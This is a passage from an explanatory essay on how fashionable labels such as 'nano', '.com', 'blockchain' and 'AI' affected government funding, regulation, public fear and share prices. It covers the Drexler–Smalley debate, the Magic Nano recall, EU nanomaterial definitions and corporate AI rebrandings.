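The initiative has no central fund. Each agency works out how much of its own budget goes to nanotechnology, and officials add up the figures. An agency's reported spending can therefore rise even if it does no more nanotechnology work. NASA's recent figures, for instance, include work in its Science Mission Directorate that it had not reported in earlier years. NASA reported $22 million in 2014 and $80 million in 2024, but the totals alone do not show how much of that increase was new research.

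Relabelling existing research as nanotechnology is unlikely to explain all of a fourfold rise in funding over nine years. The Department of Energy, for instance, built new research centres for nanoscale science. But the name was not the only possible cause of the rise. Congress doubled the entire budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, so some of the agency's increased spending on nanotechnology may have come from that overall growth.

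The U.S. Congress gave the name a legal basis in the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which authorised $3.7 billion for five agencies from 2005 to 2008. An authorisation only permits later spending, and in 2008 those agencies spent about $768 million on nanotechnology, roughly three-quarters of the $1,024 million that the act allowed. The largest single spender that year was the Department of Defense, which the act did not cover. Congress failed to renew the authorisations when they ran out, but total spending kept rising until 2010. The act shows that nanotechnology was popular in Congress, where the House had passed its own bill by 405 votes to 19, but the money did not depend on the act.

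The broad definition also made the economic forecasts easier to defend. In 2003 the National Science Foundation was predicting a market of $1 trillion by 2015. The Congressional Research Service later cited an estimate of $731 billion in sales for 2012, but that figure covered products that incorporate nanotechnology, such as faster processors, lighter car parts and stain-resistant clothes. Very little of the total came from the kind of revolution officials had described.

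The 2026 request was about a third lower than the 2025 estimate and would have cut the National Science Foundation's spending on nanotechnology from $404 million to $131 million. This is weak evidence that the word has lost its appeal, because the same budget would have cut the foundation's total funding by more than half. A 2025 review by the National Academies did recommend a new name, the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure", which would keep the initials. The change would have some substance, since the reviewers also wanted agencies to concentrate on renewing and expanding shared laboratories and equipment.

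### Who widened the word, and who narrowed it again

In a 2018 study in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, the organisation scholar Stine Grodal followed five groups in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005. She treats futurists and government officials as the core of the field, with scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers at its edge. Scientists are at the edge because many of them already had another field, such as chemistry, and identified only weakly with nanotechnology.

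Grodal distinguishes what people say a field is (its symbolic boundary) from who belongs to it (its social boundary). The futurists and officials first widened both to gain money and cultural standing. The resources then attracted the other three groups, some of whom stretched the definition further to make the field grow. This threatened the core groups' identity and access to resources, so they tried to restrict the definition and use it to decide who could claim membership.

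Drexler, who was on the losing side, gave a similar account in the abstract of his paper in *Nanotechnology* (Drexler, 2004). He complained that a broad definition let specialists give unrelated research the "Feynman mystique", and that the leaders of the resulting coalition then tried to narrow the word to exclude only his own programme. The futurists and the officials therefore both came to want a narrower field, but they disagreed about what it should include.

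Grodal's study follows the same groups for more than twenty years, so it is well suited to examining whether money or definitions changed first. Her account implies a repeated cycle in which a wide definition attracted money and the money attracted people who widened the definition again.

Companies faced the same choice on a smaller scale. For *Hedging Your Bets* (2013), Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley interviewed 59 executives from 51 North American and northern European firms between 2004 and 2006. They also checked each firm's products and technology against public records. They counted a firm as having nanotechnology capability if it worked at 1 to 100 nanometres, and 31 of the 51 did.

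Just over a third of the executives claimed the label. One, whose materials company had made the same sort of product for 50 years, now described that work as exactly what nanotechnology was. A quarter avoided the label, and almost 40% hedged. The head of a firm that the researchers call Advanced NanoSupply used its full name when she wanted excitement and its initials when she did not. She said that "nobody gets excited about chemical technology", but that investors who saw "nano" might assume she had no product to sell.

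Among executives whose firms had the capability, 46% claimed the label, compared with 25% of those whose firms lacked it. Granqvist and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between capability and the choice to claim, avoid or hedge. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 28% of the time. However, a sample of 59 people is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. The sample also included only firms that somebody already associated with nanotechnology, so it would have missed capable firms that never used the word and had no reputation in the field. Capability therefore explained little of the choice among these firms, but it might explain more in industry as a whole.

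Outsiders were no better at telling the firms apart. About 65% of executives at firms with the capability said that investors, consultants or journalists called their company a nanotechnology firm, compared with 62% at firms without it. Woolley, cited by Granqvist and colleagues, had earlier found that only 298 of 1,682 firms in five nanotechnology directories had the capability.

Most of the executives believed the label helped them get resources. One who refused to use it still thought venture capitalists would read a business plan with "nano" in the title, because none wanted to be the one who turned down the next Intel. The interviews recorded these beliefs but did not test whether investors gave companies more attention or money because of the label.

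### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

As the word "nanotechnology" spread, Drexler increasingly called his own idea "molecular manufacturing". He had used similar language in the subtitle of his technical book *Nanosystems* in 1992, so he didn't invent the phrase in response. But by 2003 he needed it, because people could no longer tell from "nanotechnology" which research he meant.

His best-known scientific opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering carbon molecules shaped like footballs. Smalley was also a leading advocate of the national initiative. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that assemblers could not work. To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to control all the atoms around the reaction site, which would take many "fingers". Because the fingers would also be made of atoms,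 they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off when the assembler tried to put it down.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosomes that build proteins, and these don't grip every atom separately. In his design, a machine would bring two reactive molecules together at the right place and angle, and an ordinary chemical reaction would then follow.

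*Chemical & Engineering News* published their exchange on December 1, 2003. Smalley accepted the comparison with ribosomes but argued that biological machines work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon chips. He also argued that pushing two molecules together would not reliably produce the intended bond without something like an enzyme to guide the reaction. Drexler answered that his machines would not need water or enzymes, because they would control reactions by positioning the molecules. Smalley thought this ignored how complicated a reaction is, and ended by accusing Drexler of scaring children with stories of self-replicating machines.

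Smalley was right that Drexler had no working device and that calculations were a poor substitute for one. But his argument about fingers applied to a machine that Drexler had not designed, and chemists had already shown that some enzymes work in liquids other than water. Jones raised the more general problem that, at this scale, surfaces stick together strongly and heat makes everything shake. The stiff gears and bearings in Drexler's designs might therefore perform badly, whereas biological machines use the shaking to move. These objections gave a funding agency reasonable grounds to prefer other projects, though none of them proved that molecular manufacturing was impossible.

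The Foresight Institute says that Smalley attacked Drexler's idea because public fear of it threatened government funding for nanotechnology. Adam Keiper, writing in The New Atlantis in 2004, was sympathetic to Drexler but thought the two men were talking past each other. Smalley may well have worried about funding, since he helped to secure it, but that doesn't affect whether his chemistry was correct.

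### How a study of molecular manufacturing disappeared

Congress came close to ordering an independent assessment of Drexler's idea. The texts show roughly when the proposal appeared and when it vanished.

Members of the House introduced their nanotechnology bill in February 2003. At a hearing on April 9, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute told the House science committee about the possible benefits of molecular manufacturing. The summary of the bill in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) describes regular outside reviews but mentions no study of molecular manufacturing. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003), members added several studies before the committee approved the bill on May 1. The version printed on May 6, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology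 Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), contained a section called "Study on molecular manufacturing". The committee probably added it on May 1, perhaps because of Peterson's testimony.

That section required the reviewers to examine the current state of the technology, identify the main barriers, review relevant research and try to reach a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, they also had to estimate when it might become commercial and recommend a research agenda.

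The act that President Bush signed on December 3 instead ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for making materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to place them, as soap molecules do when they form a film. Scientists had already demonstrated this many times. The act dropped the four tasks, the timetable and the research agenda. Its wording was similar enough to the old version that a casual reader might have missed the change.

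We have fairly good evidence about who wanted the change. *Molecular Nanotechnology* (Rawstern, 2003) collects statements from both sides, including one that Nathan Tinker of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, gave to Lovy. Tinker said the alliance had complained about the House's proposed study to the staff of Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill. The alliance wanted the government to concentrate on technologies with a demonstrable market within about 15 years.

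Tinker's colleague Mark Modzelewski publicly mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed the study. Yet in Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, Modzelewski acknowledged that people already knew self-assembly was possible. He doubted that the reviewers would consider molecular manufacturing, "knowing the parties influencing the study". Tinker's account establishes that the alliance lobbied for the change, though only a record from McCain's office could show that the lobbying was decisive.

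Drexler's supporters blamed the industry's fear of frightening the public. The final text fits this explanation only in part. Congress kept a separate study of responsible development that covered self-replicating machines and their release into the environment, and it told the programme to consider artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". Both subjects were at least as alarming as a feasibility study. Congress removed the part that might have led to a research agenda, and so to competition for money. The alliance's stated preference for quicker returns explains that deletion rather well.

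Despite the new wording, the National Research Council's 2006 review discussed Drexler's kind of manufacturing as well as simple self-assembly. It concluded that theory could not yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve, and recommended experiments to find out. A later article in The New Atlantis reports that no federal money had gone to those experiments or to the rest of Drexler's programme. The House's wording would have required the reviewers to say more about timing and research priorities. But they considered much the same question without it, and agencies still didn't fund the work, so the loss of the phrase "molecular manufacturing" probably mattered less than the agencies' doubts about the idea.

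### Was it new research or a new label?

In June 2003 Drexler said that "nanotechnology" had become little more than a marketing term, and that scientists were applying it to work they had done for decades. Clear examples are the materials company that labelled its 50-year-old products this way and a federal budget that grows when an agency counts more of its projects as nanotechnology.

Keiper made a stronger version of the charge in 2004, arguing that researchers had raised money with Drexler's promises and spent it on something else. Keiper pointed out that politicians seemed to have Drexler's machines in mind. On the day the House approved the final act, for example, Representative Michael Burgess spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". But the officials who planned the initiative had met for years to coordinate existing programmes in physics, chemistry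 and engineering, and they didn't need assemblers to justify better chips or drugs. The evidence suggests that Drexler's vision made the word exciting to some politicians, but it doesn't show that Congress would have refused to pay for the research without that vision.

The research also had its own merits. The National Science and Technology Council's 2026 supplement highlights metal–organic frameworks, porous materials that can capture carbon dioxide or collect water from air. Omar Yaghi and two other chemists won the 2025 Nobel Prize for developing them, and several federal agencies had funded Yaghi. The example also partly supports Drexler's point about relabelling. Chemists discovered the first of these materials in the late 1980s, well before the initiative existed, and could have continued to call the work chemistry.

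Most publication counts can't show how common such relabelling was, because they rise whether scientists change their subject or only their titles. In 1997 Tibor Braun and two colleagues reported that the number of scientific papers with "nano" words in their titles had grown exponentially between 1986 and 1995, so scientists were adopting the prefix before the national initiative gave them a financial reason to do so. A better test of relabelling would follow individual scientists before and after 2000 and check whether those who began to write "nano" also changed their methods, materials or the papers they cited. If they changed little besides their titles, Drexler would have been right about them.

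In 2000, the officials who managed the initiative used the name to promise a revolution that nanotechnology would bring about by itself. The 2026 supplement mostly justifies the spending by what nanotechnology contributes to artificial intelligence, quantum computing, semiconductors and defence.

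## Did the word "nano" create fear or regulation?

The broad American definition of nanotechnology covered both transparent sunscreen and, in principle, Drexler's self-replicating machines. People who feared the machines could therefore warn about "nanotechnology", and companies selling coatings and cosmetics had to respond. The word led to alarming headlines in 2003, but surveys found little public alarm, and the rules European governments later adopted covered small particles rather than machines.

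### How grey goo reached sunscreen

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler also warned that his assemblers might copy themselves using living things as raw material. If nothing limited them, the copies would make more copies and might destroy all life within days. Enthusiasts called this scenario "grey goo". Drexler included it because he feared that readers excited by cures for cancer would ignore the risks.

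The idea reached a much wider audience through *Wired* magazine. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines were dangerous in a new way because they could reproduce. Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an opponent of technology.

Joy's change of mind shows how a shared name can make progress in one technology look like progress in another. Physicists had convinced him that nanotechnology might not work any time soon. Then in 1999 a colleague told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as parts of a circuit, had become practical. This "radically changed" his opinion of nanotechnology, and he now expected a breakthrough on assemblers within 20 years. But a molecule in a circuit doesn't build anything, so progress in molecular electronics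 is weak evidence that assemblers are close. Joy did suggest that profits from molecular electronics would attract investment in all nanotechnologies. Governments did invest heavily in nanotechnology, but not in assemblers.

In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, published *The Big Down*, an attack on the field. According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), it demanded an end to research on molecular manufacturing and a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The proposed moratorium addressed concerns about nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into sunscreen and paint, and had little to do with grey goo. Regulators who had approved a substance in larger particles did not test it again as nanoparticles. ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003) points out that only four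 of the report's 80 pages discussed molecular manufacturing.

When Prince Charles, who had reportedly read ETC Group's *The Big Down*, raised concerns about nanotechnology in April 2003, British tabloids put grey goo, the idea of self-replicating machines running out of control, on their front pages. ETC Group's *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003) complained that scientists and companies were using grey goo as a straw man, ridiculing it so that they could avoid discussing whether nanoparticles were toxic. This was a fair complaint, although ETC Group had itself warned of "green goo", its name for runaway engineered organisms. Because the word "nanotechnology" covered both the particles in sunscreen and these imagined machines, it made it easier for critics to connect sunscreen with the end of the world and for promoters to treat questions about sunscreen as science fiction.

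In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a correction, arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need free-floating machines that copied themselves. A factory the size of a desktop printer could instead use fixed robot arms and purified raw materials, and an arm removed from it would be inert. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports that they still thought runaway machines were physically possible, but only if somebody deliberately did the difficult work of building them. They were more worried about people using such factories to make weapons.

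In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) regretted the catchy phrase "grey goo" and thought that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He was probably right, but the scenario was frightening under any name. Michael Crichton had already borrowed it for his novel *Prey*, according to Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*.

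### Was the public alarmed?

The British government responded in June 2003 by commissioning a study from the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering. Their survey came after the front-page stories, yet only 29% of respondents said they had heard of nanotechnology, and 19% could offer any definition. Of those who could, 68% thought it would improve life and 4% thought it would make life worse, though this small group may have been unusually interested in science. Still, most people probably weren't afraid of nanotechnology, since they didn't recognise the word.

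Awareness was also low in the United States. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 survey of 1,862 adults, about 80% of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Among those who had heard more, 81% expected benefits to outweigh risks, compared with 47% of the rest. Some researchers had inferred from similar polls that people would come to like nanotechnology as they learned about it.

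Kahan and colleagues doubted that learning about nanotechnology made people less worried about it, because the well-informed also worried less about mad cow disease and private gun ownership. Knowing about nanotechnology can't explain their attitudes to those risks. More probably, some people are generally relaxed about risk and also enjoy reading about new technology.

Their experiment tested how information about nanotechnology affects people's views of it. About 1,500 participants read only a two-sentence description of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothes and better medicines, and one on its possible risks, such as harmful particles and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits on a four-point scale. The researchers also classified participants by whether they favoured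 social hierarchy or equality, and whether they favoured individual freedom or the community. In the table, a higher score means a more favourable view, and 2.5 is the midpoint.

| Cultural outlook | Description only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
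| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The information left the overall average almost unchanged but divided people who had roughly agreed before. Hierarchical individualists became more favourable, and both groups of communitarians became less so. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Nature Nanotechnology, 2009) reports the experiment and describes the evidence as strong. The direction of the changes fits the theory, but they were small, at most 0.16 points. Their size is uncertain because the four groups together had only about 350 informed participants.

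The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the name, because all participants read the word "nanotechnology". The breadth of the term may have contributed to the division. Participants had to give a single judgment of nanotechnology, so someone who thought mainly of sports equipment was judging something very different from someone who thought mainly of hidden surveillance devices.

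### The spray called Magic Nano

In late March 2006, German discount shops sold two aerosol sprays called Magic Nano for sealing glass and ceramic surfaces. People who used them in small rooms such as bathrooms began to cough and struggle to breathe. Doctors and poison centres reported 97 cases between March 27 and March 30. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) helped start a recall within a day. BfR's *Cases of Poisoning Reported by Physicians* (2007) gives a later total of 150 cases, eight of them involving fluid in the lungs.

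At first BfR took the name "nano" at face value. *Cause of intoxications with nano spray not yet fully elucidated* (April 12, 2006) referred to "novel sealing sprays with nano particles", although the distributors had been unable to give BfR the full formula. *Nano particles were not the cause of health problems* (May 26, 2006) reported that the products contained no nanoparticles. "Nano" referred to the very thin film that the spray was supposed to leave on a surface.

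Droplet size was the most likely explanation. The aerosol cans produced droplets of about 10 micrometres, small enough to travel deep into the lungs but a hundred times the usual upper size limit for a nanoparticle. The same liquid had been sold for years in pump bottles, which make much larger droplets, and nobody had reported any harm.

The label probably made little difference to the recall. Manufacturers had withdrawn several leather sprays in Germany in 1981 because of similar lung problems, long before anyone sold such products as nanotechnology. Sprays in several countries had also caused earlier outbreaks of 100 to 200 cases each.

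An ordinary aerosol accident became an argument about nanotechnology because a company had wanted an impressive name. Sixty experts met on April 7 to consider whether nanoparticles or some familiar hazard had caused the illness. On the same day, ETC Group renewed the call for a moratorium in *Nanotech Product Recall Underscores Need for Nanotech Moratorium* (2006), while admitting "We don't really know if nanotechnology is to blame". Even after ruling out nanoparticles, the BfR recommended that manufacturers identify sprays containing them and enter them in a register. That recommendation had some justification, though, because the case had shown how little anyone in the supply chain knew about the ingredients.

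The name may also have slowed the investigation, though trade secrets were the larger obstacle. One supplier said he had told a BfR official that the liquid contained no nanoparticles, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Magic Nano shows industry*.

### From nanotechnology to nanoparticles

The two British academies had already tried to separate the risks that the word "nano" grouped together. In their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), they used the plural because they thought the technologies had nothing in common except "the tiny dimensions on which they operate". They found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They concluded that many nanotechnologies posed no new health risks and that almost all the concerns were about manufactured particles and tubes that could come loose and enter the body.

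The academies rejected a moratorium but found a gap in the law. If a company began making an approved chemical as nanoparticles, it did not have to retest it, even though the smaller form might be more toxic. The academies recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances and that companies name them in ingredient lists.

The government commissioned this report less than two months after the grey goo headlines, which may have hastened it. But its recommendations rested on research into polluted air and mineral dust, and would have made sense even if nobody had imagined a self-replicating machine.

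Regulators then had to decide which materials to classify as nanomaterials. In October 2011 the European Commission recommended defining a nanomaterial as a material in which at least 50% of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. Each particle in a larger clump counts individually.

Suppose a supplier measures 1,000 round particles from a titanium dioxide powder. It finds 600 with a diameter of 50 nanometres and 400 with a diameter of 300. The powder is a nanomaterial because 60% of its particles are in the range. But volume increases with the cube of the diameter, so the small particles make up only about 0.7% of the powder's mass:

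600 × 50³ ÷ (600 × 50³ + 400 × 300³) ≈ 0.007

If the supplier filtered out 201 of the small particles, 399 of the remaining 799 particles, or 49.9%, would be small. The powder would no longer be a nanomaterial, although it would have lost less than 0.25% of its mass.

The Commission admitted that there was no scientific basis for any particular threshold. Its advisers had suggested 0.15%, at which one small particle among the 400 large ones would have been enough for a material to qualify. The Commission chose 50% because so many materials would have qualified under the lower figure, so the rule is partly a decision about how many products regulators should have to deal with.

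The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) replaced the 2011 text. It kept the 50% rule but limited the category to materials made of solid particles, which excludes liquid droplets, for example. ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and workplace safety, called the new definition too restrictive and warned that it could weaken protection of public health. The titanium dioxide powder qualifies under both versions.

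### What the category requires

A recommended definition binds companies only once a law adopts it. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, noted in June that several laws still used the 2011 version, including REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals. Since 2020, companies registering a substance under REACH have had to describe any nanoscale forms of it and provide safety information on them.

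Cosmetics have a separate definition, which covers deliberately made materials that are insoluble or persist in the body. It sets no percentage, so a powder that falls just outside the REACH category might still count as nano in a face cream. Since July 2013, companies have had to put "nano" in brackets after the name of such an ingredient, as in "titanium dioxide (nano)". They must also notify the Commission six months before selling many of these products.

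The mark indicates size, which is only a rough guide to danger. The British academies thought that at least some nanoparticles would be more toxic than the same mass of larger particles, mainly because they have more surface for chemical reactions. In the example powder, however, the small particles make up 60% of the count but only about 4% of the surface area. If surface area determines the harm, the rule gives most weight to particles that contribute little of it. But small particles may also enter cells more easily, which is a reason to count them separately.

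The risk also depends on how people are exposed to a particle. The academies cited some evidence that titanium dioxide nanoparticles in sunscreen do not get through healthy skin, but they wanted employers to limit workers' exposure to airborne nanotubes. Size is a sensible way to decide which materials need a closer look, but those materials still have to be examined.

### The backlash that did not come

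Officials and companies had feared a repeat of the European campaign against genetically modified food, and France came closest to one. Laurent (2017), in *Democratic Experiments*, describes a national debate on nanotechnology that activists disrupted so often that the organisers moved it behind closed doors. In February 2010, participants had to register in advance, collect a map at a Paris metro station and show identification before entering a basement meeting room. Laurent calls France the only country where opponents of nanotechnology protested so radically. In 2011, France also became the first country to make companies declare "substances in a nanoparticulate state".

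Elsewhere, governments rejected a general moratorium, and American funding kept rising until 2010. *Too Enabling to Fail* (Surber, 2025) describes how governments and companies in Europe also relied on codes of conduct, technical standards and public consultations, so much of Europe's response had no legal force. Low public awareness probably helped prevent a backlash, as did the lack of a well-known accident actually caused by nanoparticles. Early attention from regulators may also have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from the others because no comparable country ignored the issue in those years.

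Legal categories gave companies a reason to avoid the word "nano", which had once helped them raise money. At one of the French meetings, food companies said that they "didn't do nano", and government officials disputed this. No binding definition applied at the time, so both sides could have been sincere. Granqvist and colleagues found that executives had avoided the label for commercial reasons before these rules existed, so regulation can't be the only cause.

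Researchers could test whether the "(nano)" mark led companies to avoid the word by analysing products from the same cosmetics brands from before and after July 2013. Some companies may have removed the nanoparticles, while others may have kept them and dropped only the word from their advertising, or left out the required mark.

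## Do investors pay for a name?

Share prices offer quick evidence of what a fashionable name is worth, because investors can react to a new name within minutes. During the internet and blockchain booms, shares in companies that adopted the fashionable word in their names rose far more than economists would have expected without the change. The evidence from the AI boom is less systematic. In all three booms, many companies announced a new line of business together with the new name, so investors may have been paying for the planned business rather than the name.

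### Measuring the gain

In an event study, economists usually work out a share's expected path from how it normally moves with the market. Suppose a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market. On the day the company announces its new name, the market rises 2% and the share rises 25%:

Expected return: 1.5 × 2% = 3%

Abnormal return: 25% − 3% = 22%

Economists add up each company's abnormal returns over the same window of several days, then average them across many companies because any single share may have moved for an unrelated reason. News reports don't use a standard window. When the drinks company Long Island Iced Tea became Long Blockchain in December 2017, its shares nearly tripled according to Reuters' *US companies that jumped ship to tech, AI businesses over the years* (2026), but rose 500% according to Wahba's *From wool sneakers to GPUs* (2026). The two reports probably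 measured the price at different moments.

### Adding ".com" and then dropping it

Companies were choosing names to please investors long before the internet. In *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, the fund manager Owen Lamont quotes Burton Malkiel's account of the "tronics boom" of 1959–62, when promoters put some version of "electronics" in the names of new shares. American Music Guild, which sold records and record players door to door, changed its name to Space-Tone before offering its shares at $2, and they rose to $14 within weeks.

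The best-known study of such names is *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), by the economists Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau. They examined 95 companies that took internet names in 1998 and 1999 and found abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. They found no sign that the gains reversed, though internet shares in general began to crash in March 2000.

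The gains were similar whether a company did a lot of internet business or almost none. If investors had been responding sensibly to news, a company that already did all its business online should have gained little from adding ".com", because investors learned nothing new from it.

In 2005 Cooper, Rau and three colleagues reported that after the crash, companies that removed ".com" from their names had abnormal returns of about 64% over the 60 days around the announcement. The longer window leaves more room for unrelated news, so this result doesn't show that dropping the word was worth nearly as much as adding it. But the two studies suggest that the value of ".com" to investors changed with its reputation, as the value of "cybernetics" did in the Soviet Union.

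### How quickly the blockchain gains faded

Blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind bitcoin, set off another round of renaming in 2017. Jain and Jain (2019), in *Blockchain hysteria*, found ten companies that had added "blockchain" or "bitcoin" to their names and compared them with other companies in the blockchain business. The blog post *The share market effects of naming companies after blockchain* (2019) quotes their main figures:

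| Days relative to the name change | Average return |
|---|---|
| 14 to 2 days before | −13.55% |
| 2 days before to 2 days after | +100.89% |
| 1 to 30 days after | +81.47% |
| 1 to 60 days after | +72.84% |
| 61 to 120 days after | −56.32% |

Whether any of the gain lasted depends on how the averages are combined. Adding the last two rows, as event studies often do, gives a gain of about 17%. Compounding them gives a loss of about 25%, which is closer to an investor's actual return because the 56% loss applies to a price that has already risen. With only ten companies, one or two extreme cases could also change the averages a lot.

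Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, in *The Impact of Blockchain Related Name Changes on Corporate Performance*, reached a different conclusion about how long the gains lasted. They studied 82 companies that changed their names between December 2015 and June 2019, some to names related to cryptocurrency and others to ordinary names. The cryptocurrency group's premium lasted up to six months, but its shares became more volatile and its short-term profits suffered. The results may differ because Jain and Jain compared the renamed companies with others in the blockchain business, whereas Akyildirim and colleagues compared them with companies that had changed their names for other reasons.

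The comparison with ordinary name changes helps test whether investors welcome any sign of a fresh start. Akyildirim and colleagues note that two studies of ordinary name changes, from 1989 and 1994, found little or no effect on share prices. *Game of names* (Sharma and Paul, 2021) also found larger gains for cryptocurrency names than for other new names, with the largest gains when investors were most enthusiastic about cryptocurrencies.

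A company could get some of this benefit without changing its name. *I am a blockchain too* examined 713 company announcements about blockchain around the world and found an average abnormal return of about 5% on the day of the announcement. This is far below the gains from renaming, perhaps because many of the announcements came from larger companies for which blockchain was a minor project. Returns were higher for smaller companies and for speculative announcements. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (2019), speculative firms made up 77% of the companies that mentioned blockchain in official US filings of important news, and such filings became more common as the price of bitcoin rose.

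### The AI renamings

The Financial Times counted at least 28 US-listed companies that had renamed or rebranded themselves around AI, according to the Yemeni news site المنتصف نت (*غسل الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2026). Farran's *AI Rebrands* (2026) gives the same count for the period since 2023 and adds figures that probably come from the same analysis. At their peaks, the companies were worth a combined $8.7 billion more than in the week before they rebranded, a rise of 106%. By July 2026 they had lost more than half of that gain, and seven were worth less than before they rebranded.

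The 106% figure exaggerates what investors gained. It uses each company's best day, so it adds up prices from different dates, and almost any volatile share will at some point trade above its starting price. It is also not an abnormal return, and makes no allowance for the general rise in AI shares. Because it adds up dollars, it mainly reflects the largest companies, some of which had a real business, such as Cipher Digital, a former cryptocurrency miner that moved into data centres for AI.

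Lamont's own examples suggest a smaller effect. He found 33 AI-related name changes on the major American exchanges between the start of 2023 and April 2026, 17 of them in 2025. As far as he knew, none of the 11 he lists had caused a spectacular jump in price. Several companies had replaced one fashionable term with another, as when Global Mofy Metaverse became Global Mofy AI. The Singing Machine Company, which sold karaoke equipment, became Algorhythm Holdings in September 2024 after buying an AI logistics firm. Reuters reports that its shares fell more than 37% that month.

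Most people heard about the trend through Allbirds, a maker of wool shoes that investors had valued at about $4 billion in 2021. In March 2026 it agreed to sell its brand and other assets for $39 million. On April 15 it said it would rename itself NewBird AI and rent out computing power, a business in which it had no experience. Its shares rose 582% that day, taking the company's value from $22 million to $148 million. The next day, a small social media firm called Myseum, with annual revenue of $550, rose 129% after adding ".AI" to its name.

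Allbirds had also announced $50 million of new financing, more than twice what the whole company had been worth. Even a sceptical investor might have paid more for the shares because of that, though probably not almost seven times as much. The way the shares traded may explain some of the remaining rise. Axios' *With Allbirds AI pivot, a familiar strategy takes flight* reports that individual investors bought only $5.2 million of the stock that day, and quotes analysts who blamed a "very shallow float", meaning that few shares were available to buy. Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching* adds that traders betting against the company had sold short almost a fifth of its stock. When the price jumped, some of them may have had to buy shares to limit their losses, which would have pushed the price higher still.

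By June the company had changed its name again, dropping "AI" to become Smartbird. It had doubled its financing to $100 million but still had no customers or data centres (Constantin, 2026, *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*). In September Piancey (2026) reported in *The shoe company that pivoted to AI is dying* that the shares had plummeted.

### The word or the plan?

A few companies have accidentally provided a cleaner test. Greenland Technologies, an industrial machinery company based in New Jersey, has nothing to do with the island of Greenland, but its shares swung in March 2025 and again in January 2026, when the island was in the news. Lamont also mentions that when quantum computing became fashionable in late 2024, shares soared in companies that had "quantum" in their names but did no work on it. None of these companies had a new plan to explain the rise, so the word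 itself must have attracted some buyers.

These buyers may have been confused, or they may have expected others to be. Either way, they could easily move the price because the companies were small. Almost all the companies in the ".com" study traded outside the major exchanges, and most companies that have taken AI names are also tiny. A similar rise in the value of a company like Nvidia would require far more money, much of it from professional investors who know what the company sells.

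Akyildirim and colleagues found that most companies that adopted cryptocurrency names had changed nothing else when they announced the new name. If a company did announce a plan, investors may still have believed in the promised business and made a poor forecast, rather than simply paying for a name. Event studies can't easily tell these explanations apart, because both predict that the share price will jump and then fall.

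The companies also chose when to change their names. The ten that Jain and Jain studied had been doing badly just beforehand. International Business Times' *Crypto's Hottest Trade Has Been Underwhelming* (2026) describes a similar pattern among companies that had bought large amounts of cryptocurrency and turned to AI after their share prices collapsed. Some struggling companies would have recovered anyway, but such a recovery would rarely double a share price in five days. It is more likely to be mistaken for an effect of the new name in studies that follow companies over several months.

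### Start-ups and false claims

Private investors usually meet the founders and can ask to see the product, so they should be harder to fool with a label. In 2019 MMC Ventures, a London firm that invests in start-ups, reviewed 2,830 European companies that were supposedly AI start-ups. In about 40% of them, it found no evidence that AI was important to what they sold. It also reported that AI start-ups raised 15% to 50% more in their funding rounds than other technology companies.

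These figures do not show that start-ups lied about AI to get funding, though people sometimes combine them to argue this. Outside websites had classified many of the companies as AI firms, and some founders may never have used the label. Genuine AI companies may also have needed more money for specialist staff and computing. A better test would compare the 40% with similar start-ups that nobody had called AI companies. MMC also had a commercial interest in appearing able to tell which companies really used AI.

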